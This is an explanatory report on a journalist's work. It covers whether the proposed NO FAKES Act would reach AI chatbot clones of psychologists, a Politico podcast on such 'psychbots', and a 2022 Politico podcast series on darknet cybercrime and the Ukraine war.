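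On 21 November 2026, Bryan Lourd, the head of the talent agency CAA, was still urging Congress to pass the bill. He argued in a New York Times essay that the principles of copyright and licensing should extend to AI copies of people, according to *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* on the entertainment news site TheWrap (Galindo, 2026). The bill will lapse if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

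The 2026 bill would give every individual a federal intellectual property right over digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness, as Donaldson (2026) explained for the law firm Holland & Knight in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*. A chatbot that answers in writing, with Seligman's ideas and turns of phrase but without his face or voice, would seem to fall outside that wording, a difficulty Chatterjee did not raise. "Ask Martin" could talk, but she did not say whether it used a copy of his voice. The bill might therefore not cover the chatbot's imitation of how he thinks, which is what made it impressive.

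The bill may, however, be stronger on jurisdiction than she expected. According to Donaldson, it would make companies liable for distributing an unauthorised replica as well as for producing one. An American platform that carried a Chinese-made copy could face a claim even if the copy's maker did not. This provision would not affect a Chinese service for users in China, the case Zhao had in mind.

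### The January 2024 podcast

Chatterjee took the story to Politico's technology podcast in POLITICO Tech's *Rise of the AI psychbots* (2024), a 16-minute episode released on 5 January. In the episode summary, the POLITICO Tech team called the chatbots "unnerving experiments from Beijing to Venice Beach" and described her story as evidence of a "policy vacuum around digital consent". The team also suggested that replicas might give experts a new way to think about their influence and legacy, which was how Seligman saw his. These are the team's words, so they are only indirect evidence of her own opinion.

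Chatterjee's CV describes the feature and a "narrative audio investigation", presumably this episode, as being about "an emerging cross-border market for AI clones of living psychologists". "Market" is a strong word for two chatbots whose builders said they had not started out for profit. But there were signs of commercial interest, since companies had approached Seligman, and Zhao hoped to stand out among Chinese mental health products.

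### Cybercrime and the war in Ukraine

POLITICO Tech ran the cybercrime podcast as a limited series in December 2022. It covered the darknet, a part of the internet reached through special software that hides users' identity and location. Criminals use darknet forums and markets to trade stolen data and hacking tools, and to find partners.

The episode dates match the ten parts listed on Chatterjee's CV. POLITICO Tech's *The who's who of darknet forums* (2022), the second episode, came out on Tuesday 6 December. POLITICO Tech's *The prime target for cybercrime* (2022) marked the halfway point that Friday, and POLITICO Tech's *The darknet prosecution puzzle* (2022) opened the second week on Monday 12 December. If one episode came out each weekday from 5 December, the fifth would fall on 9 December and the tenth on 16 December. POLITICO Tech's *The person behind the keyboard* (2022) came out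 on 16 December and was also about the war's effect on cybercriminals, so it was almost certainly the finale.

Chatterjee's role in the series is harder to establish. The notes for the 16 December episode use "we" without naming a reporter. Chatterjee includes the podcast on her CV without specifying whether she presented, reported or produced it, although she lists audio editing software among her skills. The front-page feature is probably "Shadowboxing and geopolitics on the dark web", a story recommended in the 12 December episode notes. Those notes do not name its author, so this identification is based on the story's subject and timing.

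The series began with the criminals and moved on to the people pursuing them. The second episode introduced the people who built well-known forums, and the communication tools and cryptocurrencies their members relied on. It also examined how the war had changed cooperation among criminals. Halfway through the series, a former military cyber-intelligence officer discussed how the defence community and private companies learn from each other, and the threat inside the United States from foreign states working through the criminal underground.

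The second week covered the difficulty of prosecuting cross-border crimes. Zia Faruqui, a federal magistrate judge in Washington and former prosecutor, talked about the unconventional thinking such cases require. The POLITICO Tech team found that a few digitally skilled investigators and prosecutors were leading the change in strategy across federal agencies. In POLITICO Tech's *How Europeans police the darknet* (2022), Laurens Cerulus, a Politico journalist in Brussels, discussed the Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime investigations. The episode also covered the views of Europol, the EU's police agency, on working with American investigators and tracing cryptocurrency payments.

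The 16 December episode returned to the criminals through an interview with a "malware librarian". The POLITICO Tech team presented the librarian as a neutral party who could explain how the war had played out in the underground and why people attack critical computer systems. Someone in that position can watch both sides, but one observer's account of people who hide their identities is hard to check.

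Later research supports the idea behind the series. In *Lawless cyberspace*, Rodeheffer (2025) drew on sources including trial documents, Russian-language forums and hackers' memoirs, and concluded that the war had divided the Russian and Ukrainian cybercriminal communities. Rodeheffer found that cybercrime continued after the split, with some networks profiting from Russia's efforts to evade financial sanctions and tens of thousands of scammers in Ukraine concentrating on defrauding Russians.
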